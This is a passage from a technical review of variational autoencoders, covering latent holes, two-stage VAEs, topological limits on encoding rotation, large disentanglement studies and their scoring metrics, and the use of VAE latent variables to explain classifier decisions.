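Daly and colleagues suggest that small networks need the variational penalty to become smooth, while large ones become smooth through ordinary training. They call their evidence weak. It is also indirect, because they scored reconstructions and random samples and did not measure smoothness. Their VAEs also had a KL weight of only 0.01.

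Daly and colleagues tested the noise explanation more directly by adding Gaussian noise to the input of a plain autoencoder's decoder. More noise made both reconstructions and samples worse, and somewhere between standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 the model began to perform worse than the VAE. They say this is not definitive. The loss did not fix the scale of the codes, so a standard deviation of 0.5 could be large or negligible compared with the distances between them. A VAE also adjusts its noise for each picture and latent variable, which this experiment did not allow.

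### Latent holes

Researchers have two ways of looking for latent holes, which are regions that are likely under the prior but contain few codes from the data. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model.

One way compares densities. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, define the density gap at a code z as

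ln [q(z)/p(z)],

where q is the aggregated posterior and p is the prior. A strongly negative value means a hole. Suppose half the pictures have a mean of −1 on some latent variable, the other half have a mean of 1, and σ is 0.3 for all of them. At z = 0, where the prior is densest, q is about 0.005 and p is about 0.40. The gap is −4.4, which means that codes are 78 times rarer there than the prior implies.

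The VAE loss penalizes this hole only mildly. The KL penalty on the latent variable is 1.25 nats per picture. Of this, 0.69 nats is the information that distinguishes the two groups, and only 0.56 nats comes from the mismatch between q and p. Widening the noise would fill the hole but make the groups harder to distinguish. The hole remains if widening the noise raises the reconstruction error by more than it lowers the KL penalty.

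Posterior collapse fills holes in the latent space, but only because the codes then carry no information. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary VAEs trained on text collapsed and had no holes, and that holes appeared when they applied effective remedies for collapse. A perfect match with the prior is therefore a sign of a good latent space only if the codes also carry information.

The other way to find holes looks for sudden changes in the decoder's output. Luca Falorsi and colleagues introduced it for images in 2018. One moves through the latent space in small steps, and for each step computes

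(distance between the two outputs)/(distance between the two codes).

An unusually large ratio marks a hole. This is a failure of smooth decoding, and it can occur in a region full of data.

In *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, Li, Peng and Lin (2021) adapted this test to sentences. They trained five kinds of VAE on four datasets, including restaurant reviews and Wikipedia. The models had 32 latent variables, and the search followed the eight directions in which the codes varied most. Each step was a hundredth of the smallest noise level the encoder gave any training sentence. They collected 10,000 holes for each combination of model and dataset, and found that holes were common and close together.

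Neighbouring codes on either side of a hole in the latent space often decoded to unrelated sentences, such as "a crowd smiles at people" and "an old man plays with his dogs". A slider with such jumps would be of little use for explanation.

The sentences decoded from holes were only slightly worse than normal. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a pretrained language model finds a text hard to predict. For the ordinary VAE on restaurant reviews, perplexity averaged 428 for codes in holes, 386 for codes just beside them and 18,241 for an untrained decoder, so these holes do contain information. On each dataset, the models with denser holes also tended to produce less natural text, though each correlation is based on only five models.

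The method of Li and colleagues has two weaknesses as a test of continuity. It counts a step as a hole if the ratio is an outlier compared with other steps, so a very smooth decoder could have as many "holes" as a rough one. Text also consists of separate words, so some jumps are unavoidable. Without a plain autoencoder for comparison, the results cannot show whether the variational penalty made the jumps rarer.

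### The two-stage VAE

Dai and Wipf (2019) explain in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* why a VAE can reconstruct pictures very well and still leave its codes far from the prior. They assume that the data lie on an r-dimensional surface inside a d-dimensional space. For example, 4,096-pixel pictures of a heart that varies in five continuous factors would have r = 5 and d = 4,096.

The argument applies when the model learns η², the noise variance that the decoder assumes, instead of keeping it fixed:

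1. As the reconstructions improve, the model can lower η². With Gaussian pixels, the reconstruction part of the loss then falls like (d/2) ln η².
2. To reconstruct this precisely, the encoder has to reduce the noise in r latent variables. This raises the KL penalty by about −(r/2) ln η².
3. The total changes like ((d − r)/2) ln η², which falls without limit as η² approaches 0.

In the heart example, halving η² lowers the loss by about 1,418 nats, whereas correcting the mismatch in the two-group example would lower it by 0.56 nats. Training can therefore nearly always lower the loss more by fitting the surface a little more closely than by spreading the codes correctly over it. Dai and Wipf proved that the best solutions reconstruct every data point perfectly, but that the loss can reach its lower limit even if the model assigns the wrong probabilities to different parts of the surface. Such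 a model would find the set of possible hearts but might generate too many large ones.

If d = r, the term ((d − r)/2) ln η² disappears, so the loss has a finite minimum that a model reaches only by matching the true distribution. The two-stage VAE meets this condition by training a second VAE on the codes of the first. These codes fill the whole latent space because the latent variables that the first VAE does not need contain pure noise. A plain autoencoder would work as the first stage only if its number of latent variables happened to be close to r, since its codes would otherwise lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the latent space.

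To generate a picture, the computer draws a code u from a standard Gaussian, the second decoder turns u into a first-stage code z, and the first decoder turns z into a picture. The second VAE needs less than 5% of the total parameters. It has to train separately because in joint training the extra parameters only help fit the surface.

Dai and Wipf measured the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are the same. The second stage reduced it greatly, and the samples improved on all four datasets, over ten runs each:

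| Dataset | Mismatch with a Gaussian, first → second stage | FID of samples, one stage → two stages |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.85 → 0.43 | 54.5 → 12.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.37 → 0.40 | 60.0 → 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.08 → 0.00 | 76.7 → 72.9 |
| CelebA | 7.42 → 0.29 | 60.5 → 44.4 |

Ghosh and colleagues did not reproduce the improvement. The two-stage VAE's samples scored 49.7 on CelebA and the ordinary VAE's scored 48.1, with similarly small differences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so the benefit probably depends on details such as how well the first stage reconstructs its input.

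Even where the second stage works, it does not make the path between two clusters gradual. In the two-group example, the second decoder has to stretch a Gaussian variable u into two separate clusters. It stretches u most at the hole between them, where a step of 0.12 in u moves z from −0.5 to 0.5. Random samples now rarely land in the hole, but someone moving a slider for u would still see the picture change abruptly there.

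It also leaves the first-stage latent variables as they were, because it never changes the first encoder or decoder. If z₁ mixed a heart's position and size before, it still does. The new variables in u are close to independent Gaussians but, as the impossibility theorem implies, they need not match the factors either. Dai and Wipf illustrate this with pictures of people who differ in gender and age, where all four combinations are equally common:

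| Picture | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| young woman | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| old woman | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| young man | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| old man | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In both codes the two variables are independent and together identify the picture exactly. Changing only the first variable changes only gender in code A, but in code B it turns a young woman into an old man. A two-stage VAE that learned code B could still generate all four kinds of picture in exactly the right proportions.

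### Why a rotation does not fit on one axis

Better training might reduce holes and decoder steepness, which are matters of degree, but no training can remove the jump that occurs when a single latent variable encodes the whole rotation angle.

Suppose an encoder gives a heart at angle θ the value f(θ) on one latent variable, and f is continuous. If θ advances by half a turn, the two terms in the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) swap places and the difference changes sign, so it must be 0 somewhere along the way. At that angle, the heart and its upside-down version have the same value. A single latent variable can therefore distinguish every pair of opposite orientations only if it jumps at some angle.

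De Haan and Falorsi (2018), in *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding*, explain that the encoder can be continuous only if the latent space has room for the data's true shape, and that the codes then leave low-density regions around that shape. With two latent variables, the heart's rotations can form a ring, as the sine and cosine of the rotation angle would. The middle of the ring is then a latent hole, where a standard Gaussian prior is densest.

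A ring solves the problem for the heart but not for every shape. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, give the example of an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner. Turning it 120 degrees only moves the mark to another corner, so the two pictures are nearly identical, but the code for rotation has to move a third of the way round the ring. On a ring of radius 1, the straight-line distance between the two codes is 2 sin 60°, or about 1.73.

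If the two pictures are 0.01 apart, the encoder must magnify that difference 173 times. The magnification grows without limit as the mark gets fainter. Without any mark, the same picture would need three different codes, which no encoder can provide.

The code for a triangle could go round the ring three times per full turn, so that a 120-degree turn returns it to its starting point. But the code for a heart still has to go round once per full turn, so the same movement of the code would turn a triangle by 10 degrees and a heart by 30. Reading the angle would then require knowing the shape, and disentanglement should avoid that kind of mixing. The squares and ellipses in dSprites raise the same problem, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn and an ellipse after a 180-degree turn.

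Bouchacourt and colleagues proved more generally that no continuous encoder can separate a finite group of transformations, such as rotations in fixed steps, from everything else if it has to do so for every possible picture. In their simplest case, a three-pixel picture shifts sideways and wraps around. Most pictures have three shifted versions, which need three position codes, but an all-black picture looks the same after every shift, so it cannot have three codes.

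The theorem may not apply to a dataset with no symmetrical pictures, but nearly symmetrical ones still force the encoder to be steep. In the experiments, a VAE, a β-VAE and a VAE with capacity annealing mostly separated rotation when every picture was a handwritten 4. With all ten digits they failed, and rotating a digit changed many latent variables. These changes were not confined to a small group of directions, so rotating the latent axes would not have fixed the problem. Symmetry is a likely cause, since a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down, and an upside-down 6 resembles a 9. But Bouchacourt and colleagues could not rule out that larger models with more training would do better.

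These limits apply to plain autoencoders as much as to VAEs, because both have continuous encoders.

### Circular latent spaces and distributed effects

If the designer knows that a factor is circular, the latent space can be a circle too. The encoder outputs two numbers and divides them by their length, which gives a point on the circle. The prior is uniform around the circle, so no samples fall in an empty middle. But De Haan and Falorsi proved that an encoder defined on all possible inputs must still break down for some of them, though these can lie outside the real data. For example, if each rotated heart gradually fades to the same grey picture, its angle has to disappear somewhere, and the division by length fails where both numbers are 0.

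A circular space can also be hard to train. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) trained such a VAE on pictures of a rotating L-shaped block. Of the three runs it shows, only one arranged the rotations correctly. In the other two, the encoder's two outputs traced a figure eight that crossed near (0, 0), instead of a ring. Dividing the outputs by their length to place them on the circle then turned the two loops into separate arcs, and the code jumped between them.

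Esmaeili and colleagues proved that if different angles keep different codes throughout, gradual training cannot fix codes that are in the wrong order around the circle, because they would have to pass through one another. Training also has trouble fixing a code that goes round the circle twice per turn, or not at all. The number of times it goes round can change only if the outputs pass through (0, 0), and training tends to move them away from there. Real training takes finite steps and sometimes escapes these problems, but this can be slow. Esmaeili and colleagues propose posteriors with several peaks, which let the code switch from one part of the circle to another, and report that training then succeeds more often.

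The model's designer must also choose the right shape in advance, which is harder for other factors. For rotations in three dimensions, De Haan and Falorsi examined four natural designs and found that only one could work. An analyst looking for unknown concepts will not know which shape to choose.

Bouchacourt and colleagues instead let a transformation change the whole code. In their model, rotating a picture by one step shifts the numbers within each block of the code by one place, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 1, 2). The model can represent a symmetrical picture with a block such as (2, 2, 2), which stays the same when shifted. An autoencoder with a one-layer linear encoder and no variational penalty learned rotations and sideways shifts in this way, including on simple shapes where the version with a separate rotation code failed.

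This method needs pairs of pictures from before and after a transformation, and the number of steps in a full cycle. Its theory covers only transformations that repeat after finitely many steps, and does not cover an object turning in three dimensions, which hides some of its surfaces. For explanation, the main drawback is that no latent variable stands for rotation any more, so an analyst cannot read the orientation from a single number. The analyst can still apply the rotation to the code and see whether a classifier's decision changes.

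### A fairer comparison

The evidence that VAEs have more continuous latent spaces is strongest for smooth decoding, but it is mostly theoretical. Noise penalizes a steep decoder wherever posteriors overlap, but Ghosh, Daly and their colleagues scored sets of images and didn't measure how steep the decoders were. For coverage, the interpolation results show a modest advantage for the VAE on some data, but a simple limit on code size can match it. Smooth encoding has the least support. The noisy-channel argument suggests that a VAE will place similar images close together, but none of these comparisons tested whether it does so more than a plain autoencoder, and symmetrical images limit how smooth either encoder can be.

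A direct test would be to train four models with the same architecture, each with many random seeds: a plain autoencoder, one with only a penalty on code size, one with that penalty and fixed noise, and a full VAE. Researchers would compare models with similar reconstruction error, so that differences in blur did not affect the result, and rescale every code to unit variance before measuring steepness.

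Datasets with known factors would make all three properties measurable. To test smooth encoding, one could move a heart by one pixel and measure how far its code moves. To test smooth decoding, one could move from one code to another in small steps and record the largest change in the picture at any step. To test coverage, one could encode two hearts 10 pixels apart and check whether the midpoint of their codes decodes to a heart 5 pixels from each. Unlike FID, this test would detect both a blend of the two hearts and a sudden jump from one to the other.

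## How reliably trained VAEs recover the true factors

A latent space can be smooth and still mix every factor into every latent variable. Researchers have tested for this mixing far more thoroughly than for smoothness. They train models on datasets with known factors and score how well the latent codes separate those factors.

### Plain autoencoders against VAEs

Rolínek and colleagues also scored plain autoencoders and ordinary VAEs in their comparison of full and diagonal posteriors, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

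| Data | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE, full posteriors | VAE, diagonal posteriors | β-VAE, diagonal posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Flat square | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.31 | none | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| Curved square | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.42 ± 0.24 | none | 0.73 ± 0.16 |

The ordinary VAE has no scores on the squares because too many of its latent variables collapsed. The β-VAE with full posteriors did about as well as the plain autoencoder, or worse. This fits the argument that diagonal posteriors, rather than the KL penalty alone, determine the axes.

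The β-VAE's lead is probably a best case, since Rolínek and colleagues chose β by the disentanglement score, which requires factor labels. The scores also need a baseline. On the flat square, a plain autoencoder averaged 0.71 even though nothing should make it favor any particular axes. On dSprites, the best average was only 0.33.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues made a newer comparison in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), scoring modularity on four image datasets. For each latent variable, they measured the fraction of each factor's entropy that it removes, then divided the largest fraction by the sum of the fractions. They rescaled this ratio so that an even mixture scores 0, and averaged over the latent variables. With two factors, a 90-to-10 split scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. The plain autoencoder averaged 0.40, close to what Nelson and colleagues later found for theirs,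 while β-VAE and β-TCVAE averaged just under 0.6.

VAEs beat plain autoencoders whose codes receive no further processing, but Hsu and colleagues did better still without a KL penalty. Their model gives each latent variable a short list of allowed values, rounds the encoder's output to the nearest one, and is trained with unusually strong weight decay. They reasoned that a decoder will tend to give each value a consistent meaning if it has to build every picture from a few reusable values. On Shapes3D the model's modularity was 0.99, although it divided factors among more latent variables than β-TCVAE did. Removing either the rounding or the weight decay made the results worse.

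### The 12,000-model study

Average scores don't show how much the result depends on the random seed. Locatello and colleagues measured this by training 12,600 models, covering six methods with six penalty strengths each, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The methods were β-VAE, capacity annealing, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. The datasets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and three harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, background noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. Every model had ten latent variables and the same network architecture.

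They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from how they had trained it. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and they attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. No method was consistently best, and on Cars3D, a run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting.

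This would be acceptable if users could recognize a good run. Locatello and colleagues first looked at quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total loss, but none of them correlated consistently with disentanglement across datasets.

Next they tried to carry good settings over from labelled data. They picked a seed, a dataset and a disentanglement score at random, and found the method and penalty strength that did best there. They then trained with those settings on another seed and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well:

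| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The bottom-right figure is only slightly better than chance, even with ties counted as successes. It fell to 52.7% when *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) added the robot-arm pictures of MPI3D as an eighth dataset. The top-left figure shows that even on the same dataset with the same score, good settings lost about one trial in five, because the settings don't control the random seed.

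The study by Locatello and colleagues is limited to one architecture and to six penalty strengths per method, fixed in advance. Some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths. But a user without labels would also have to choose an architecture and a penalty strength without knowing which would work best.

### Independent samples, correlated means

People inspecting a VAE usually look at the encoder's means, but most of the methods try to make the *sampled* codes independent. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the means become independent too by fitting a Gaussian to the means and another to the samples, then computing the total correlation of each. As the penalties got stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalizes covariances between the means.

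Noise can produce this pattern. Suppose two latent variables have means with variance v and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 1 − v to each. The correlation between the samples is then 0.9v. If v is 0.9, the samples have a correlation of 0.81 and a total correlation of 0.53 nats. If a stronger penalty reduces v to 0.2, these values fall to 0.18 and 0.02 nats. The total correlation of the means is 0.83 nats in both cases, so the stronger penalty has made the samples less dependent without changing the dependence between the means.

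The factors in these datasets are independent, so if each latent variable followed a different factor, the means would be independent too. Some of the measured correlation may be harmless, because tiny movements in nearly collapsed variables affect the measure as much as large movements do. But when the correlated variables are active, an analyst who changes one and holds the other fixed will create codes that the encoder rarely produces for real images.

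### Choosing the runs that agree

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a way to find good runs without labels. Their method relies on the idea that disentangled codes are all alike, but each entangled code "is entangled in its own way". They base the first claim on work by Rolínek and colleagues, which implies that successful runs on the same data should learn the same axes, apart from order and sign. Their support for the second claim comes mostly from experiments in which separately trained networks learned different internal codes.

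The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many models, with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. For each pair, measure how strongly every latent variable in one model matches every latent variable in the other, ignoring signs. Leave out collapsed variables. Each remaining variable contributes its strongest match squared, divided by the sum of all its matches, and the pair's score is the average contribution.
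4. Give each model the median of its pair scores.

Suppose matches are measured by ordinary correlation, and two runs on the hearts data both learn position h and size s, which are independent and have equal variance. Each latent variable has one match of 1 and one of 0, so the pair of runs scores 1. If one run learns the mixed variables a and b instead, all four correlations are 0.71 and the pair scores 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35.

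Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 models, including ones that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and Shapes3D. Their ranking of the models had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based scores, and 0.60 when they compared each model with models of every setting. The label-based scores correlated only slightly better with one another, at 0.67 on average. In one test, the method's correlation was still 0.51 with only five comparisons per model, against 0.61 with 45.

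This answers the claim that nobody can pick out good runs without labels, but it has two weaknesses that Duan and colleagues acknowledge. It cannot find a single good run among many bad ones, because no other run would match it. It also doesn't penalize models for missing factors, and those that learn only some factors often score higher than those that learn them all.

Runs can also agree without recovering the true factors. The procedure tests only statistical identifiability, so two runs that both learn a and b score a perfect 1. Duan and colleagues consider this an advantage because there may be several good sets of factors. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based score would penalize whichever description the labels do not use. An analyst could probably work with either. The result is harder to accept in the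 earlier example of face photographs, where every run might agree without having a latent variable for skin tone.

How often runs that agree with one another have also found the true factors therefore depends on the data, and the standard datasets may be unusually easy. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) argues that all the VAE methods succeed on dSprites and Shapes3D because the factors there happen to line up with the directions that VAEs prefer. It tests this by altering every picture in both datasets in a way that adds little variance, and disentanglement scores dropped drastically as a result. Since a VAE's preferred directions depend on the dataset in a consistent way, runs on the altered pictures could still agree with one another and be wrong about the factors.

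### Factors that vary together

The factors in all these datasets are independent, which is rare elsewhere. Träuble, Creager and colleagues give foot length and height as an example of correlated factors in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). People can easily imagine one changing without the other, but a model trained only on data from real people might learn a single variable for overall size.

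Träuble and colleagues proved that when the factors are correlated and the prior is the usual independent one, a model can match the data's distribution exactly only if its code is entangled. This is worse than the impossibility theorem implies, because a disentangled code no longer fits the data as well as an entangled one. A disentangled model would generate every combination of foot length and height, including ones that hardly ever occur. If the two were Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, treating them as independent would lower the average log-likelihood by 0.83 nats per example, whereas treating their sum and difference as independent would not lower it, because they are independent. A VAE's other biases would have to outweigh that difference for it to learn the disentangled code.

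To find out whether they do, Träuble and colleagues made one pair of factors correlated in each of several datasets and left the rest independent. The probability of a combination of values c₁ and c₂ was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty strengths and five seeds, which makes 180 models for each dataset and each σ. With further experiments on pictures in pairs, the total came to 4,260 models.

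They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code, with higher numbers meaning more entanglement. In each cell below, the first number is for the correlated pair and the second is the median for the other pairs:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
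| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two movements | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two datasets, where the methods had more trouble separating even the uncorrelated factors. Weak correlations had little effect on any of the three.

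Models trained on Shapes3D data in which size and angle were strongly correlated typically used two latent variables for these factors. One changed size and angle together, along the trend in the data, and the other changed them in opposite directions, across the trend. Even the model with the best DCI disentanglement out of 180 did this. Träuble and colleagues warn that a score averaged over all factors can hide the problem, because the other factors are well separated.

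The codes still contained the information needed to separate size from angle. The best model could reconstruct combinations of the two that had never appeared in training, and it encoded them where one would expect from the pattern of the training codes. A linear regression fitted on 100 labelled pictures reduced the entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor worked better, often giving perfect DCI disentanglement, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. This result partly answers the worry about natural pairs, but the method still requires pairs in which size changes, if only slightly, while the angle stays the same.

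### How far to trust the scores

All of these results depend on scores that sometimes contradict one another. Locatello and colleagues give an example from Shapes3D, where a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I look about equally disentangled when one moves their sliders:

| Model | Mutual information gap | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE is twice as good as the DIP-VAE-I by the first score but clearly worse by the second. Locatello and colleagues suspect that the DIP-VAE-I is better, because one of the FactorVAE's other latent variables slightly changes the object's shape.

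The two scores disagree because only the mutual information gap penalizes duplicate latent variables, and only DCI disentanglement directly penalizes a variable that encodes several factors. For example, dSprites has 192 combinations of horizontal position and size. A single latent variable could encode both factors by assigning each combination a number from 1 to 192, while the other variables encode nothing. An exact calculation of the mutual information gap would give this code the maximum score of 1 for both factors, yet the variable would be unusable as a concept because it mixes position and size. VAEs are unlikely to learn such a code, and in practice the two scores usually rank models similarly, but a high gap alone doesn't establish that each latent variable has one meaning.

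Which factors appear most entangled can also depend on the measure. For their best Shapes3D model, Locatello and colleagues found that object colour and size were the most entangled factors according to the decision trees used for DCI, but viewing angle and wall colour were the most entangled according to mutual information. An analyst would therefore distrust different concepts depending on which measure they used. The scores are repeatable if there are enough labels. Computing them twice with 10,000 pictures gave much the same ranking of models, but the rankings were noticeably less stable with 100 pictures.

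Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores more systematically. They built codes directly from known factors instead of training models, so any wrong result had to come from the score itself. Much of their criticism concerns the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is common in identifiability research. It matches latent variables with factors one to one and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs.

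When the factors are strongly correlated, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of a mixed code can provably approach 1. For example, take two factors h and s with equal variance, and a code whose variables are 3h + 2s and 2h + 3s, so that both depend heavily on both factors. If h and s are independent, the code's MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98, even though the code mixes them just as much.

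However, the inflation depends on the kind of mixture. For the sum and difference of h and s, the same correlation lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference becomes less correlated with either factor. The VAEs of Träuble and colleagues learned something close to a sum and a difference, so their MCC might not have been inflated.

Joshi and colleagues found other failures too:

- MCC stays at 1 when a code perfectly represents one factor out of ten and omits the other nine.
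- DCI disentanglement rises for a mixed code as it gets more latent variables. In one test it went from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latent variables as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.
- Pure noise can get a high MCC, because with many latent variables and few samples, some will match a factor by chance. In one test with half as many latent variables as samples, noise scored 0.83.

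The last problem is probably minor for the VAEs discussed so far. Joshi and colleagues estimate that chance matches contribute about √(2 ln m/n) for m latent variables and n samples. With ten latent variables, that is 0.21 for 100 samples and 0.02 for 10,000. The problem is more serious for large language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions and for which researchers may have only a few hundred labelled samples.

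It is also unclear how often trained VAEs run into the other failures. Joshi and colleagues did not cover encoders with random noise or categorical factors, and a VAE trained on dSprites involves both. They advise scoring a random code alongside the real one, which is easy to do. Because the plain autoencoder scored 0.71 on the flat square, an untuned autoencoder may be worth scoring as well.

### Realistic data

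There is less evidence from realistic pictures, and most of it is unfavourable. MPI3D is a useful middle case because its photographs are real but its factors are known and independent. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues found that the VAEs' reconstructions captured most factors clearly, but the shapes of the small objects were sometimes hard to see. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) compares β-VAE with a newer VAE that, like the model of Hsu and colleagues, restricts latent variables to a set of learned values. The newer model separated factors well on the rendered pictures of Shapes3D and Isaac3D, but on MPI3D the sliders of both models changed several properties at once.

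Researchers writing in 2026 mostly assume that VAEs fail on harder data. Simon and colleagues describe VAEs as succeeding on data with well-separated factors, typically synthetic data, and failing when the factors depend on one another. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) makes a similar point about artworks, where separate latent variables for style and content no longer work because the two affect each other. Both claims are judgements about earlier research, not results of new tests.

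A convincing test would need real measurements whose factors researchers control. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes a suitable apparatus, a tunnel in which light passes through polarizers. It was designed for testing methods that try to recover the causes behind raw measurements, and was meant to be simple enough that any general method of this kind should work on it. Plain autoencoders and VAEs could be tested on the same data.

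*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* compares VAEs on tabular data rather than images, including some artificial datasets with known factors. β-VAE found too many factors half the time, and FactorVAE found too few half the time. The paper's own method did best, but partly on a score that the paper also introduces. The older methods' errors still matter for explanation, because an analyst with unlabelled data would not know how many concepts to expect.

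In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*, Rossi (2025) trained β-VAEs on a Dutch bank's records of account activity. Each record covered 20 features of an account over a year. Rossi tried between 25 and 100 latent variables and values of β from 1 to 10,000. No setting was best for every purpose. Low values of β kept the detail but mixed the features together, intermediate values separated them better, and high values made the latent space collapse.

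Nobody knows the true factors behind a bank account, so Rossi scored the latent variables against the yearly average of each input feature. This is sensible for a bank, whose staff already think in terms of those features. But it measures whether the latent variables match a list that people drew up beforehand, not whether the VAE has found what generated the data. A latent variable that tracked an unlisted pattern, such as money leaving an account soon after it arrives, could score poorly even if it was the most useful concept in the model.

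## Whether VAE concepts explain a classifier's decisions

A latent variable can match a real factor in the images without explaining a classifier's decisions, because the classifier may ignore that factor. A VAE trained only on images gets no information about which factors the classifier uses, so researchers have to vary the latent variables and see how the classifier's output changes.

### Changing one latent variable at a time

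The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a VAE on pictures like those the classifier sees.
2. Encode a picture, decode the code, and record the classifier's output for the reconstruction.
3. Change one latent variable, hold the others fixed, and decode again.
4. Record the new output and look at what changed in the picture.

If the output moves, the analyst names the visible change and reports it as a reason for the decision. This goes wrong when the latent variable mixes two properties. In an invented example, a classifier separates handwritten 1s from 7s using only their slant, and its probability for "7" is

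1/(1 + e^(−0.4(slant − 10))), with the slant in degrees.

Suppose a classifier gives a digit with strokes 3 pixels wide and a slant of 5 degrees a probability of 0.12 of being a "7". Raising latent variable 1 by one unit widens the strokes by 1 pixel and adds 5 degrees of slant. Raising it by two units therefore gives strokes 5 pixels wide and a slant of 15 degrees, and the probability rises to 0.88. An analyst who notices mainly the thicker strokes will label the variable "stroke width" and conclude that thick strokes make the classifier answer "7", but thickening the strokes alone would leave the probability at 0.12.

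Suppose each unit of latent variable 2 also widens the strokes by 1 pixel but reduces the slant by 5 degrees. Raising it by two units lowers the probability from 0.12 to 0.002. Both variables look like stroke width but have opposite effects, which should make the analyst suspicious. Raising both by one unit widens the strokes to 5 pixels without changing the slant, and the probability stays at 0.12. This test would expose the mistake, but an analyst would probably try it only after suspecting that the variables were mixed.

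### Training latent variables to influence the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, use the classifier while training the VAE. They divide the latent variables into causal variables, which should affect the classifier's output, and others that represent whatever else varies in the pictures. Training maximizes

influence + λ × fit to the data,

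where the fit is the negative of the usual VAE loss. The influence is the mutual information between the causal variables and the class that the classifier assigns to the decoded picture. The method needs the classifier's probabilities and gradients, but nobody has to label any concepts.

To estimate the influence, the method draws values for the causal variables, combines each with many random values of the other variables, decodes the results, and averages the classifier's probabilities. For example, suppose half of the causal values give an average probability of 0.9 for a class and the other half give 0.1. The overall average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each half has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the influence is about 0.37 nats.

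Mutual information normally measures only association, but here it measures causal influence because the method sets the latent variables independently of one another before decoding them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation depends on their modelling choices.

They also analysed a linear decoder on round Gaussian data, where an ordinary VAE has no preferred axes. They proved that, with one causal variable and a linear classifier, the best solution aligns the causal variable with the direction the classifier uses and makes the other variables perpendicular to it. The classifier therefore determines the causal variable's direction, which the data alone would not.

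With several causal variables, some of the ambiguity returns, because mixing these variables among themselves in a reversible way does not change their joint mutual information with the output. The influence term can distinguish concepts that affect the classifier's output from those that do not, but it cannot separate two concepts that both affect it.

In the first test, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one causal variable and seven others to explain a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. Varying the causal variable opened and closed the loops that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and the classifier's output changed. Varying the others changed properties such as thickness and skew but not the output.

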